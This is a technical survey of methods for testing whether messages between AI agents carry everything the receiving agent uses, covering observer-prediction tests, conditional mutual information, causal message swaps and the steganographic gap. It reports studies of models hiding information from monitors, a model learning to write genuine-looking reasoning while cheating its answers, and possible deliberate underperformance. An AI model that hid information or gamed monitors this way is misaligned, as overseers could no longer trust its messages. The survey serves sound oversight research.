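In Farooq and Iqbal's rescue task, success rose from 35.2% to 38.8% as penalties on communication cut traffic from about 2,900 to 800 bits per episode. They trained new agents for each penalty, so the agents may have learned to use their messages better. The number of bits alone doesn't determine success, since agents with a fixed schedule used about as many bits (850) but succeeded only 26.5% of the time. Agents with no messages succeeded 13.8% of the time.

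### Distraction against lost information

In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to explain both the rises and the falls. They first prove that a chain of agents can reproduce whatever a single agent does if messages can be any length, because each agent can pass on its entire context and the next can continue from there. They conclude that splitting a task among agents helps or hurts because of what the messages leave out.

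For limited messages, they use an objective called the information bottleneck, which rewards a message for being small and for keeping what is useful. Let X be everything in the sender's context, W the receiver's own instructions, and Y the correct outcome of the receiver's subtask. The sender should choose M to minimise

I(X; M) − β I(M; Y | W)

The weight β sets how much useful information counts compared with brevity. Passing on the entire context means M = X, and subtracting the two values gives the gain from a shorter message:

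gain = H(X | M) − β × Δ, where Δ = I(X; Y | W) − I(M; Y | W)

The first term measures how much of the context the message leaves out, and Δ is the useful information lost. Yu and colleagues assume that β is larger for stronger models, which can find what they need in a long context and so benefit less from a short one.

The formula follows from the objective by simple algebra, but the objective counts every omitted bit as a benefit. Suppose the context holds 1,000 bits, of which two matter, and the message contains one of those two. The gain is 999 − β, so for any β below 999 this message scores higher than the full context, even though the receiver is missing half of what it needs. Yu and colleagues didn't measure β. They judged from the structure of each task how hard it would be to write a sufficient message, so their experiments test a general pattern rather than the formula.

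The table shows the advantage, in percentage points, of agents linked by short messages over a single agent that followed the same sequence of subtasks but saw all the earlier text.

| Benchmark | Length of a sufficient message (judged) | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Short | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts online) | Short | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
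| TravelPlanner, common-sense checks | Short | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Longer | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | Longer | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| WorkBench (office software) | Very long | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

Short messages helped wherever Yu and colleagues had expected them to be sufficient, though never by more than three points for the strongest model. The clearest loss was on TravelPlanner's hard constraints, such as a total budget, which depend on the whole itinerary. The WorkBench results are less convincing because, with 210 tasks, a change of −0.5 points is one task and −1.4 is three.

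The comparison also overstates the benefit of the messages, because the single agent with imposed subtasks often did worse than an ordinary single agent. With GPT-4o mini on WebShop, the linked agents beat the agent with imposed subtasks by 8.6 points but succeeded only 30.3% of the time, compared with 35.3% for an ordinary agent that planned its own work.

Yu and colleagues came closest to a capacity test by removing needed facts from the messages. On WebShop, the receiver got only a product's name, without its price, its attributes or the path to its page. GPT-4o mini's success rate fell from 30.3% to 22.5%, while Qwen3.5-27B's fell by one point. On ALFWorld, they removed the location and state of the object that the receiver had to use. The success rate fell by 1.5 points for the two weaker models and by 5.2 for the strongest.

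They take these declines as causal evidence that losing information lowers performance. The declines on ALFWorld are surprisingly small, given that the receiver supposedly needed the missing facts. The receiver worked in the same simulated house as the sender, so it could probably find the object by looking for it.

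## Predicting the receiver's action from the message alone

Swapping or shrinking messages interferes with the system. A tester can also let the system run normally, record many cases, and check whether the messages are enough to predict what the receiver does. If adding the sender's private context improves the prediction, the messages left out something related to the receiver's actions.

Message sufficiency is the condition that the private context never improves the prediction:

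P(A | M, W, X) = P(A | M, W)

As before, A is the receiver's action, M the message and X the private context. W stands for the receiver's known inputs, such as its prompt.

A sufficient message can be inaccurate. If the sender writes "blue" for a red object and the receiver picks the large blue box, the message still predicts the choice. A sufficient message can also give false reasons for the action. "Take the large red box, because the client asked for it" predicts the choice whether or not any client asked. A message can even be sufficient when the receiver doesn't use it, since a receiver that always picks the large red box is predictable from any message.

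### Two observers

The test compares two observers, which can be people or models. The message-only observer sees the message and the receiver's known inputs. The informed observer also sees the private context.

1. Run the system on many cases with fresh secrets, and record the private context, the message, the known inputs and the receiver's action.
2. Set some of the cases aside. Use the rest to train both observers, or as examples in their prompts.
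3. On each held-out case, have both observers give a probability to every possible action.
4. Score each observer by its log loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the action that the receiver took.
5. Average each observer's losses and subtract the informed observer's average from the message-only observer's.

Log loss is 1 bit when the observer assigns the receiver's actual action a probability of ½, and 2 bits when it assigns ¼. The difference in average log loss between predicting from the message alone and predicting from the message plus the private context estimates how many bits the context adds, which is the conditional mutual information. Accuracy is a cruder measure. If the private context raises an observer's confidence in the right action from 60% to 90%, its best guess and accuracy stay the same, but its log loss falls.

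Held-out cases matter because the informed observer has more text to memorise and would look better on cases it had already seen. If the known inputs include a folder where the sender saves its notes, both observers can read the leaked information there, and the difference between them will be zero.

Suppose the message in the coloured-box example names only the colour. The table gives the lowest average loss, in bits, that each observer could achieve.

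| Receiver | Message-only observer | Informed observer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the colour, always guesses "large" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the colour, tosses a coin for the size | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the right box | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the message is only "red", an observer who sees nothing else can only give each of the two red boxes a probability of ½, even though the receiver always chooses the right one. Someone who has seen the file can predict every choice, so the receiver got one bit of information that was not in the message.

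The tester has to record the action in enough detail. If the tester records only the colour of the box the receiver picked, the receiver that is always right passes the test.

### The receiver's own randomness

The coin-tossing receiver shows why the test needs two observers. The message-only observer predicts its actions as badly as those of the receiver with a bypass, but information about the file would help only with the bypass receiver.

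The receiver's random choice of words limits how well any observer can predict its action. A tester can estimate this limit by rerunning the receiver on identical inputs. If it picks the large red box in 80% of the reruns and the large blue one in the rest, no observer can average less than 0.72 bits of loss on that case or be right more than 80% of the time. An informed observer that does much worse than the limit either predicts poorly or is missing one of the receiver's inputs.

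Randomness also makes small leaks harder to find. Suppose the size reaches the receiver in a tenth of the runs. The difference between the observers is about 0.05 bits if the receiver guesses "large" in all the other runs, but only about 0.007 bits if it tosses a coin in those runs. The tester can reduce the problem by making the receiver always choose its most probable words, although it may then behave differently than it does in normal use.

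### When the message states everything

Suppose the sender writes "The object is large and red", but the receiver ignores the message and reads the size and colour from a shared file. Both observers predict every choice, so the difference is zero and the system passes the test, although the message had no effect.

This happens because the message leaves no uncertainty about the private context. The difference can never exceed that uncertainty, H(X | M), so the test can detect a bypass only for facts the message omits.

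Swapping messages between cases exposes the problem. If the tester delivers "The object is small and blue" from another case, the receiver still picks the large red box. If the tester swaps messages at random and runs the two-observer test on the new records, the message-only observer's loss rises to 2 bits while the informed observer's stays at 0. With a receiver that follows its messages, both losses stay at 0.

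An overseer who read the original messages would have had a correct account of what the receiver knew, but only because the sender reported everything. If the sender began to omit the size, the receiver would still act on the size.

### Information that an observer can use

Shannon's measures assume an observer that finds every pattern in the data, but real observers miss some. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns nothing.

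They therefore define information relative to a family of predictors, V, such as all the predictors that a certain kind of model can learn. H_V(A | M) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can achieve when it sees the message, and H_V(A) is the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(M → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | M)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can create usable information, which is impossible with Shannon's measure. Decrypting a message is an example. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which counts what one variable adds for a given family when the predictor already has another. The two-observer test estimates this quantity:

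I_V(X → A | M, W) = H_V(A | M, W) − H_V(A | M, W, X)

Xu and colleagues require that a predictor can always ignore its extra input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. A language model given a long contract along with a one-page summary may not ignore the contract, and could predict worse than it would from the summary alone. The informed observer's loss would then be too high, and the test would understate what the message left out. A weak message-only observer makes the test overstate what the message left out, because it misses information the message contains.

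The score for a single case can be negative even when the predictors are good. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a case-by-case score, where a negative value means the model would have done better without its input. A tester can use these scores to find the cases in which the private context helped most, and read those first.

Xu and colleagues also prove that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate if the family isn't too complex, but the guarantee is loose. If the predictors never give an action a probability below about 0.7%, then with 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, one part of the error bound is 1.24 bits, which is more than the effect in the box example. A second part grows with the complexity of the family. In practice, testers will rely on the much narrower confidence intervals from held-out cases. Those intervals apply only to the two observers in the test, and better observers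 might give a different result.

### Choosing the observer

The choice of observer determines what the test measures. In the earlier example, the sender reveals the size by how it words its sentence about the colour. A person who takes the sentence literally can't predict the size of the chosen box, so the difference is 1 bit, as it would be with a bypass. An observer trained on enough past cases learns the pattern, and the difference falls to zero. A tester looking for a bypass therefore needs an observer that can learn whatever conventions the agents have. To find out whether an overseer can rely on reading the messages, the tester needs an observer that reads as the overseer does.

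A copy of the receiver suits the first purpose because it may share the receiver's conventions from the start, but for the same reason it is a poor substitute for a human reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains an observer to predict a model's outputs with the help of explanations, using the same architecture for both. It also trains a baseline observer on the same cases without explanations. A tester can add a similar baseline, an observer that sees the receiver's known inputs but not the message, to measure how much the message contributes to the prediction.

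That baseline can be surprisingly good. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as observers to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations of how the classifiers worked. On several datasets, observers that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so an observer that always gave the correct class would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, the observers must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Three of the four observer models improved slightly when they saw explanations, and the fourth did worse.

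When the class names were hidden behind labels such as "Class 1", the best-scoring "explanation" only revealed which class each label stood for and contained nothing about how the classifier decided. A message to an agent could similarly score well by stating the expected action and none of the facts behind it. Poché and colleagues recommend using more cases in which the observed model is wrong, adding a baseline that gives away the answer, and trying several observers.

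People are the most relevant observers for oversight, but they are slow and can be overconfident. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. When the volunteers saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction. This task is harder than predicting an action from the message that prompted it, because the explanation concerned a different question. Still, an overseer's feeling that they understand a message is poor evidence that they can predict what the receiver will do.

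Models were poor substitutes for the volunteers. The explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, since the stronger model already predicted fairly well without them. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. More fluent text doesn't necessarily help model observers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which used GPT-5-mini as the observer, predictability seemed to depend more on the information in an explanation than on its fluency.

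### What the receiver gets and what a reader gets

The steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues compares the receiver with an outside reader directly. It replaces log loss with any score the tester cares about, such as accuracy on a chosen task. Let U_V(Y | W) be the highest average score that any agent in family V can reach on the correct answers Y from the known inputs, and U_V(Y | W, M) the highest when it also has the message. The usable information is now the gain in score:

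I_V(M → Y | W) = U_V(Y | W, M) − U_V(Y | W)

The gap is the receiver's gain minus the reader's. Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, which is the share of the receiver's gain that the reader misses. In the wording example, the gap was 50 percentage points and the receiver gained 75, so the normalised gap was two thirds.

Anwar and colleagues trained models to use private conventions while tracking a coin through a series of flips. When the receiver and the reader were the same model, the normalised gap was about zero. When the reader knew none of the receiver's conventions, it was 0.92. A reader that knew some of them gained 37 points to the receiver's 52, a gap of 0.29. In another pairing, the reader lacked the same number of conventions but the gap was 0.70, so counting the conventions a reader doesn't know can't replace testing the reader.

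The reader's general ability also matters. A 3-billion-parameter reader started from a lower score than the 14-billion-parameter receiver, so it gained more from fully legible text and the gap was negative. In a different experiment, readers built on the same model as the receiver had smaller gaps than readers built on a newer model. Related models may share conventions, in which case a reader closely related to the receiver would make messages look more readable than they are to other models. Anwar and colleagues also suggest that stricter safeguards in the newer model could explain the difference.

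A gap of zero also doesn't mean that the text states its content openly. In one experiment, a model was trained to summarise loan applications and then predict the decision from the summary alone. In the training data, the decision depended on the applicant's nationality, but the model was penalised for mentioning it. With the summary, the trained model and an untrained reader both predicted about 88% of decisions correctly, because the summary's style revealed the decision to any capable model. But neither could work out the nationality from the summary, so an overseer would have learned the outcome without learning what it was based on.

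The result also depends on the task. For the same altered texts, the gap was near zero when the task was to answer the original question, but large when it was to tell whether the writer had mentioned being evaluated. Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of tasks based on specific threats. They also warn that poor prompting can exaggerate the gap by making the reader look worse than it is, and that a receiver could deliberately underperform to hide a gap.

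The gap can't replace a search for bypasses, because it is a valid measure only if the receiver and the reader have the same other inputs. In the box example, suppose the message openly states the colour and a bypass supplies the size. The message raises the receiver's score from 50% to 100% and the reader's from 25% to 50%. The resulting gap of 25 points wrongly suggests that the message has hidden content. If the bypass supplies both colour and size, the receiver gains nothing from the message and the gap is −25 points.

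### Models that must predict through named concepts

Researchers have found the same difficulties in concept bottleneck models. One part of such a model scores an input, such as a photograph of a bird, on concepts that people can understand, such as "black wings". Another part predicts the species from those scores. The first part corresponds to the sender, the scores to the message and the second part to the receiver.

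*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) expresses the assumption behind these models as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the concepts C are known, the photograph X should add almost no information about the species Y. This condition has the same form as message sufficiency, but Y is the true species rather than the model's prediction, so it tests whether the concepts contain enough information for the task.

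When the list is too short, training tends to make the model encode the missing information in the scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. The model may learn to encode this in small differences in its tumour grade score. A doctor who corrected the grade would then also change the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

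They measure the leakage in a concept by comparing the learned score ĉ with the true value c:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)] / H(Y))

The result is above zero when the score carries more information about the answer than the concept itself does. Accuracy can fail to reveal this. On one synthetic dataset, two models predicted the concepts equally well and labeled 99.0% and 99.1% of examples correctly. When the researchers replaced the scores with the true concepts, the first model did as well as those concepts allow, while the second fell 30 percentage points short. Similar pairs on two other datasets differed by 14 and 67 points. Replacing the scores is much like delivering a corrected message, and a drop in accuracy shows that the model was relying on something besides the named concepts.

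Across eight datasets, the correlation between leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. In models that trained the two parts separately and passed on only a yes or no for each concept, leakage was close to zero, as the design guarantees. The choice of observer also affected the result in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, where Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their leakage measure depended on the classifier they used to compute it.

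Low leakage in the scores doesn't rule out a bypass. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports this leakage for four designs, each trained once. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.0017, but only because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores didn't have to carry any information.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth accepting. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model that can't leak is often less accurate, and its concepts still can't fully explain the task. A leaky model can still respond properly when people correct its concepts, if it is trained to do so. This position is reasonable if the goal is an accurate model that accepts corrections. It is less helpful to an overseer who wants to learn from the messages what passed between two agents, because the overseer can't read the leaked facts.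 A sender that writes ordinary language can also state the missing fact, which a fixed list of concepts doesn't allow.

### Answering from the reasoning alone

Another approach is to build sufficiency into the system. Viteri and colleagues did this with their model that answers from its written reasoning alone, a method they call Markovian training. The reasoning can be at most 150 tokens long, and the model's reward is

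ln p(correct answer | its reasoning) − ln p₀(correct answer | reasoning by the untrained model)

where p₀ is the probability that the untrained model gives. A penalty keeps the wording of the reasoning close to what the untrained model would write.

The answering step sees only the reasoning text, so the question can affect the answer only through that text. The reasoning therefore satisfies message sufficiency by construction, even when the answer is wrong. It may still be insufficient for a correct answer, and training makes this less common. Over five sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 19.2% before training to 66.6%. A version that could still see the question while answering reached 70.2%, so removing the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average.

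Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting tokens, changing characters or cutting off one end. On average, the restricted model's accuracy fell 8.9 points more than that of the version that could see the question. The extra loss was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.3 on GSM8K. On long addition problems, the restricted model lost 1.5 points less, but both versions relied heavily on the text there. Changing a fifth of the characters made each version lose about half of its correct answers.

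These results confirm that the restricted model depends on its reasoning more than the other version does, as expected, since it has no other information to use. They don't show that the reasoning is faithful, and Viteri and colleagues don't claim that it is. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that leads to it. The researchers consider this unlikely because the text is short and has to stay close to the untrained model's wording, but they haven't yet studied how people read it.

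## Conditional mutual information between hidden context and action

The two-observer test estimates conditional mutual information, and its result depends on how well the observers predict. Conditional mutual information itself depends only on how often each combination of private context, message and action occurs, so a tester can use those frequencies to calculate what perfect observers would find in a given system.

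Conditional mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about the action A when someone who knows the message M also learns the private context X:

I(X; A | M) = H(A | M) − H(A | M, X)

In terms of probabilities,

I(X; A | M) = Σ p(x, m, a) log₂ [ p(a | m, x) / p(a | m) ]

Tulsiani's *Information and Coding Theory* (2025) defines conditional mutual information as an average over messages. For each message M, one computes the ordinary mutual information between the context X and the action A among the runs with that message, then weights the result by how often the message occurs. The average is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and A are independent within every group of runs that share a message. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* writes this condition as a Markov chain, X → M → A.

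In the coloured-box example, the message names only the colour. I(X; A | M) is 0 bits if the receiver guesses the size and 1 bit if it knows the size from elsewhere. These values match the differences between the two ideal observers.

### The chain rule and the data processing inequality

The chain rule splits what the message and the action together reveal about the private context:

I(X; M, A) = I(X; M) + I(X; A | M)

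For the receiver that knows the size, this is 2 = 1 + 1, because the message contains the colour and the action adds the size.

The chain rule also explains why processing a message can't add information about the file, a result known as the data processing inequality. If X → M → A is a Markov chain, then

I(X; A) ≤ I(X; M)

The proof expands I(X; M, A) with the chain rule in both orders, which gives I(X; M) + I(X; A | M) = I(X; A) + I(X; M | A). The Markov assumption makes I(X; A | M) zero, and I(X; M | A) can't be negative, so I(X; A) ≤ I(X; M). For a pair of agents, the assumption holds if there is no bypass and the shared inputs are the same in every run.

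Without the assumption, the same equation still gives a lower limit:

I(X; A | M) ≥ I(X; A) − I(X; M)

Breaking this limit reveals a bypass, but a receiver can also bypass the message without breaking it. Suppose a receiver ignores the message, always picks a red box, and takes the size from the file. Its action shares 1 bit with the file, and so does the message, so the inequality holds. Yet I(X; A | M) is 1 bit, because the action depends on the size and the message gives only the colour.

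### A shared random bit

Shared inputs that vary from run to run can make I(X; A | M) positive when no bypass exists. Let the private context X be a random bit, and let both agents see another random bit, W. The operation "xor" gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The sender writes M = X xor W, and the receiver computes A = M xor W.

| X | W | M | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
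| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The action always equals X. Among runs with the same message, X is 0 half of the time and 1 half of the time, so I(X; A | M) is 1 bit. But the receiver used only M and W, and W was independent of X. M and W together determine the action, so I(X; A | M, W) is 0.

X could therefore reach the receiver only through the message. A reader who sees only the message learns nothing about X, as was the case when a shared coin toss made the sender swap its colour words.

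Leaving out W can even suggest a transfer that never happened. If the receiver ignores the message and outputs W, its action is independent of X, but I(X; A | M) is still 1 bit because M and X together determine W. Tulsiani uses the same three-bit arrangement to show that conditioning can raise mutual information from 0 to 1. As *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models* (2026) points out, the value of conditional mutual information depends on which distinctions the conditioning variable includes.

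Conditioning on too much can hide a leak, for example, when W includes the folder with the sender's notes. W should therefore contain only inputs that the private context can't affect, such as a prompt or random seed fixed before the sender opens the file.

### Which claim each quantity tests

The shared bit helps to separate the four claims that people make when they say a message carries what the next agent uses.

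| Claim | Quantity | Value needed | Value in the shared-bit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message contains the information | I(X; M given W) | Above 0 | 1 bit |
| The receiver acts on the message | I(M; A given W) | Above 0 | 1 bit |
| No other route carries the sender's information | I(X; A given M and W) | 0 | 0 bits |
| A reader gets from the message what the receiver gets | I(X; M given W) − I(X; M) | 0 | 1 bit |

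The receiver knows W and the reader doesn't, so the last row measures how much the reader misses. It assumes the reader can decode anything the message contains. A person may miss more, and the steganographic gap measures that better.

The second row is weak evidence if there may be a bypass, because the action can then match a message that the receiver never read. Swapping the message avoids this problem.

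Information about an action can also be irrelevant to the overseer. Anwar and colleagues study written reasoning and split the information it gives about a model's output into two parts. One part concerns the attribute a monitor looks for, such as whether code cheats its tests, and the other concerns everything else about the output. They prove that reading the reasoning can help a monitor only if the reasoning carries information about the output beyond what the prompt gives. This condition isn't sufficient, because all of that information may concern other attributes, such as variable names.

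### Holding the message fixed

Conditional mutual information describes runs as they happened. A causal test intervenes instead. The tester holds the message fixed, changes the sender's private context, and checks whether the receiver's action changes. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls the result a controlled direct effect, and *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces such comparisons to work that Robins published in 1986. For two private contexts x and x*, and a message m,

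CDE(m) = E[A | do(x), do(m)] − E[A | do(x*), do(m)]

The symbol "do" means that the tester sets the value. If A is 1 when the receiver picks a large box and 0 otherwise, the effect is a difference between two probabilities. For the coloured boxes, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the sender on a file that describes a large red object, and save its message, "red".
2. Change the size in the file to small and run the sender again, so that its notes, timing and tool calls can reflect the new size.
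3. Discard the new message and deliver the saved one.
4. Compare how often the receiver picks a large box in the two conditions.

The second run of the sender is necessary because a tester who only edits the file after the sender has finished would miss a leak through the sender's notes.

Fixing the message removes every influence on it, including that of W, so the tester doesn't have to record W or know that it exists. In the shared-bit example, if the tester always delivers 0, the receiver outputs W, which is 0 half the time whatever X is, so the direct effect is zero.

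The tester can also express the result in bits. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes a measure by Ay and Polani called information flow. It has the same form as conditional mutual information, but its probabilities describe what happens when the tester sets the context and the message. The table compares the measures in bits. W is constant except in the shared-bit row.

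| System | I(X; A given M) | I(X; A given M and W) | Flow with the message imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message names the colour, receiver guesses the size | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Message names the colour, size leaks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared random bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Message names both, receiver ignores it and reads the file | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, only the causal test finds the bypass, because it makes the message and the file disagree.

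The causal test can still miss a bypass if the tester tries too few messages. Pearl gives the example of a drug that works only when the patient also takes aspirin. A trial that fixes aspirin intake at zero shows no direct effect, while one that fixes it at a normal dose does. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) also notes that the direct effect can depend on the value at which the intermediate variable is fixed. Similarly, a receiver might open the sender's notes only when the message mentions them. A single message can reveal a bypass, but to rule one out the tester has to cover the messages that the sender might write.

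Pearl also defines a natural direct effect, which is the drug's effect when each patient keeps the aspirin intake they would have had without the drug. This is hard to measure in medicine because it usually requires observing the same person with and without treatment. Software agents are easier to study because the tester can save the message generated from the original file and replay it after changing the file.

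A direct effect of zero doesn't show that the message is useful, because the direct effect is also zero for a receiver that always picks the large red box. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the intermediate variable (here, the message) as a second factor that the experimenter sets, and explains that this approach can't define an indirect effect. The tester therefore needs a separate test of whether the receiver uses the message.

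Rare events can also make a large effect look small in bits. In Schamberg and colleagues' lottery example, winning greatly changes how much a person spends, but almost nobody wins, so the lottery and spending share almost no information. Suppose one private context in 1,000 contains a request to delete an account, and the receiver learns of it through a bypass and always obeys. The leak can't exceed about 0.011 bits on average, even though it determines whether the account is deleted. A test can avoid this problem by making each value of the secret equally likely. Schamberg and colleagues instead define measures for one specific value of the cause.

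### Estimation by counting

When there are few possible secrets, messages and actions, a tester can calculate conditional mutual information by counting how often each combination occurs and putting the proportions into the formula. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) does this for agents that send symbols from a set of seven. It uses 10,000 episodes to check whether an agent's message depends on its context once its state is known, and sets the pass mark at 0.01 bits, compared with the 2.81 bits that one symbol can carry. The study also intervenes by replacing the agent's state while holding everything else fixed, and records the agent's most common message.

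Counting tends to give a positive estimate even when the true value is zero, because random matches never balance exactly. With N runs and k possible values of each variable, the average error is roughly

(k_X − 1)(k_A − 1) k_M / (2N ln 2) bits

With two sizes, two choices and two messages, the conditional mutual information estimated from 200 runs averages 0.007 bits even when there is no bypass. That is as large as the true value for a receiver that learns the size in a tenth of runs and otherwise chooses at random with equal probability. With 16 secrets, 16 actions and four messages, the estimate is still about 0.065 bits with 10,000 runs and no bypass. Shuffling the secrets among runs with the same message shows how large the estimate is by chance, provided that the message carries no information about the secrets.

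Counting fails more dangerously with free text. If every message is unique, each group contains one run, so the action never varies within a group. The estimate is then zero, even if the receiver reads the sender's file every time.

*Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) studies how many samples a test needs to distinguish zero conditional mutual information from a value of at least ε. If each of three variables has d values, the number of samples needed to learn all their probabilities grows at least as fast as d³, but testing needs far fewer. Apart from logarithmic factors, doubling the number of possible messages raises the paper's upper bound on the samples needed for testing by at most 83%. Even so, the bound for the 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token messages is more than 10³⁷ samples. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel conjecture that the bound is tight and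 prove this for some cases.

### Estimates from trained models

For longer messages, a tester can train a classifier to distinguish real records from altered ones, in which each secret is replaced with another that was equally compatible with the message. In the box example, the receiver with a leak always picks the size in the file, so size and choice match in every real record but in only half of the altered ones. Given equal numbers of both, a matching record is twice as likely to be real as altered. Averaging the log₂ of this ratio over the real records gives 1 bit, the correct value. A poorly trained classifier would usually give a lower estimate.

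Variational methods replace an unknown probability with a trained predictor's guess. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a network q to predict agents' actions from their messages, which gives a lower bound on the information the two share. To test for a bypass, one can have the predictor guess the secret from the message and the action:

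I(X; A | M) ≥ H(X | M) + E[log₂ q(x | m, a)]

If the message contains no information about a random size, H(X | M) is exactly 1 bit. A predictor that always assigns the correct size a probability of 0.9 then gives a lower bound of 0.85 bits on the conditional mutual information. This bound holds however poor the predictor is, unlike the difference between two trained observers, but an estimate from a limited number of runs needs a margin for sampling error.

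Mutual Information Neural Estimation, or MINE, trains a network f to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled ones. It then computes the average of f over real pairs minus ln of the average of eᶠ over shuffled pairs. For conditional information, *HiMaCon* (2025), a study of robot manipulation, combines four such estimates:

I(X; A | M) = I(X; A) + I(X, A; M) − I(X; M) − I(A; M)

The identity is exact, and for the leaked size it gives 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1 bit. But each of the four terms has its own estimation error, and errors of 0.1 bits in each can add up to 0.4 bits.

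There is little evidence so far that general estimators of this kind work on agents' messages. *NMINE* (2026) reports better accuracy than a nearest-neighbour method on Gaussian data with one to eight dimensions. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) uses kernels to estimate a different measure of conditional dependence, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports that neural estimators can be reliable when a few hidden factors explain the dependence, and adds consistency checks, bias correction and confidence intervals. A leaked size is such a factor, but it is still worth planting a leak with a known amount of information to check that the estimator finds it.

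Conditional mutual information is easier to estimate for language models, because they compute the probability of whatever they write. Anwar and colleagues measure how much a model's output depends on its reasoning, using the same kind of ratio that He and colleagues use for summaries. They divide the probability of the output after the actual reasoning by its average probability over 16 samples of reasoning for the same prompt. The mean logarithm of this ratio is a lower bound on the conditional mutual information. With 16 samples, this bound can't exceed 4 bits.

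The researchers used the estimate as a training reward. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved hard mathematics problems, and any negative number earned the same reward as the right answer. A monitor checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a cheating answer, and adding the estimate to the reward reduced this behaviour. A model could raise the estimate by copying its output into its reasoning, but the researchers didn't see this happen.

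A tester can adapt the method to a pair of agents by holding the message fixed, rerunning the system with several secrets, and recording the receiver's probability of the same action each time. If the receiver's complete input is identical for every secret, the probabilities are identical too, and the estimate is zero. The estimate measures information flow rather than conditional mutual information, because the tester has imposed the message.

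He and colleagues replace small negative estimates with zero. That does little harm when the true value is several bits. In a bypass test, where the true value may be zero, it would raise the average, so the tester should keep the negative estimates.

### Redrawing the secret

A tester who only wants to know whether the value is zero doesn't have to estimate it. Candès and colleagues proposed the conditional randomisation test, which *Panning for Gold* (2016) describes. Applied to agents, it works like this:

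1. Choose a score that should be high if there is a bypass, such as the number of runs in which the receiver's choice matches the size in the file.
2. Compute the score for the real records.
3. For each run, draw a new secret from its distribution given the message, p(x | m), without looking at the action. Keep the message and action as they were, and compute the score again.
4. Repeat this K times, and count the redraws that score at least as high as the real records.
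5. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (K + 1).

If the action is independent of the secret given the message, the real secrets are another draw from the same distribution, so their score will be in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of runs and any score. A poor choice of score therefore makes the test less sensitive but doesn't raise the false alarm rate above 5%.

Suppose the message omits the size, and the receiver's choice matches it in 65 of 100 runs. Redrawn sizes match the choice in 50 runs on average, and in 65 or more about 0.2% of the time. With 999 redraws, the p-value is around 0.003. Detecting a smaller leak takes more runs. If the size reaches the receiver in a tenth of runs and the receiver chooses at random in the rest, about 620 runs give an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level.

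The test needs the correct p(x | m). *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) describes the general approach as assuming as much as possible about the distribution of the inputs and as little as possible about how the outcome depends on them. In most sciences the distribution of the inputs is hard to know. Here the tester chose how to draw the secret, and a language-model sender's token probabilities supply the rest. Multiplying the probabilities of the message's tokens gives p(m | x), and Bayes' rule gives

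p(x | m) = p(x) p(m | x) / Σ p(x′) p(m | x′)

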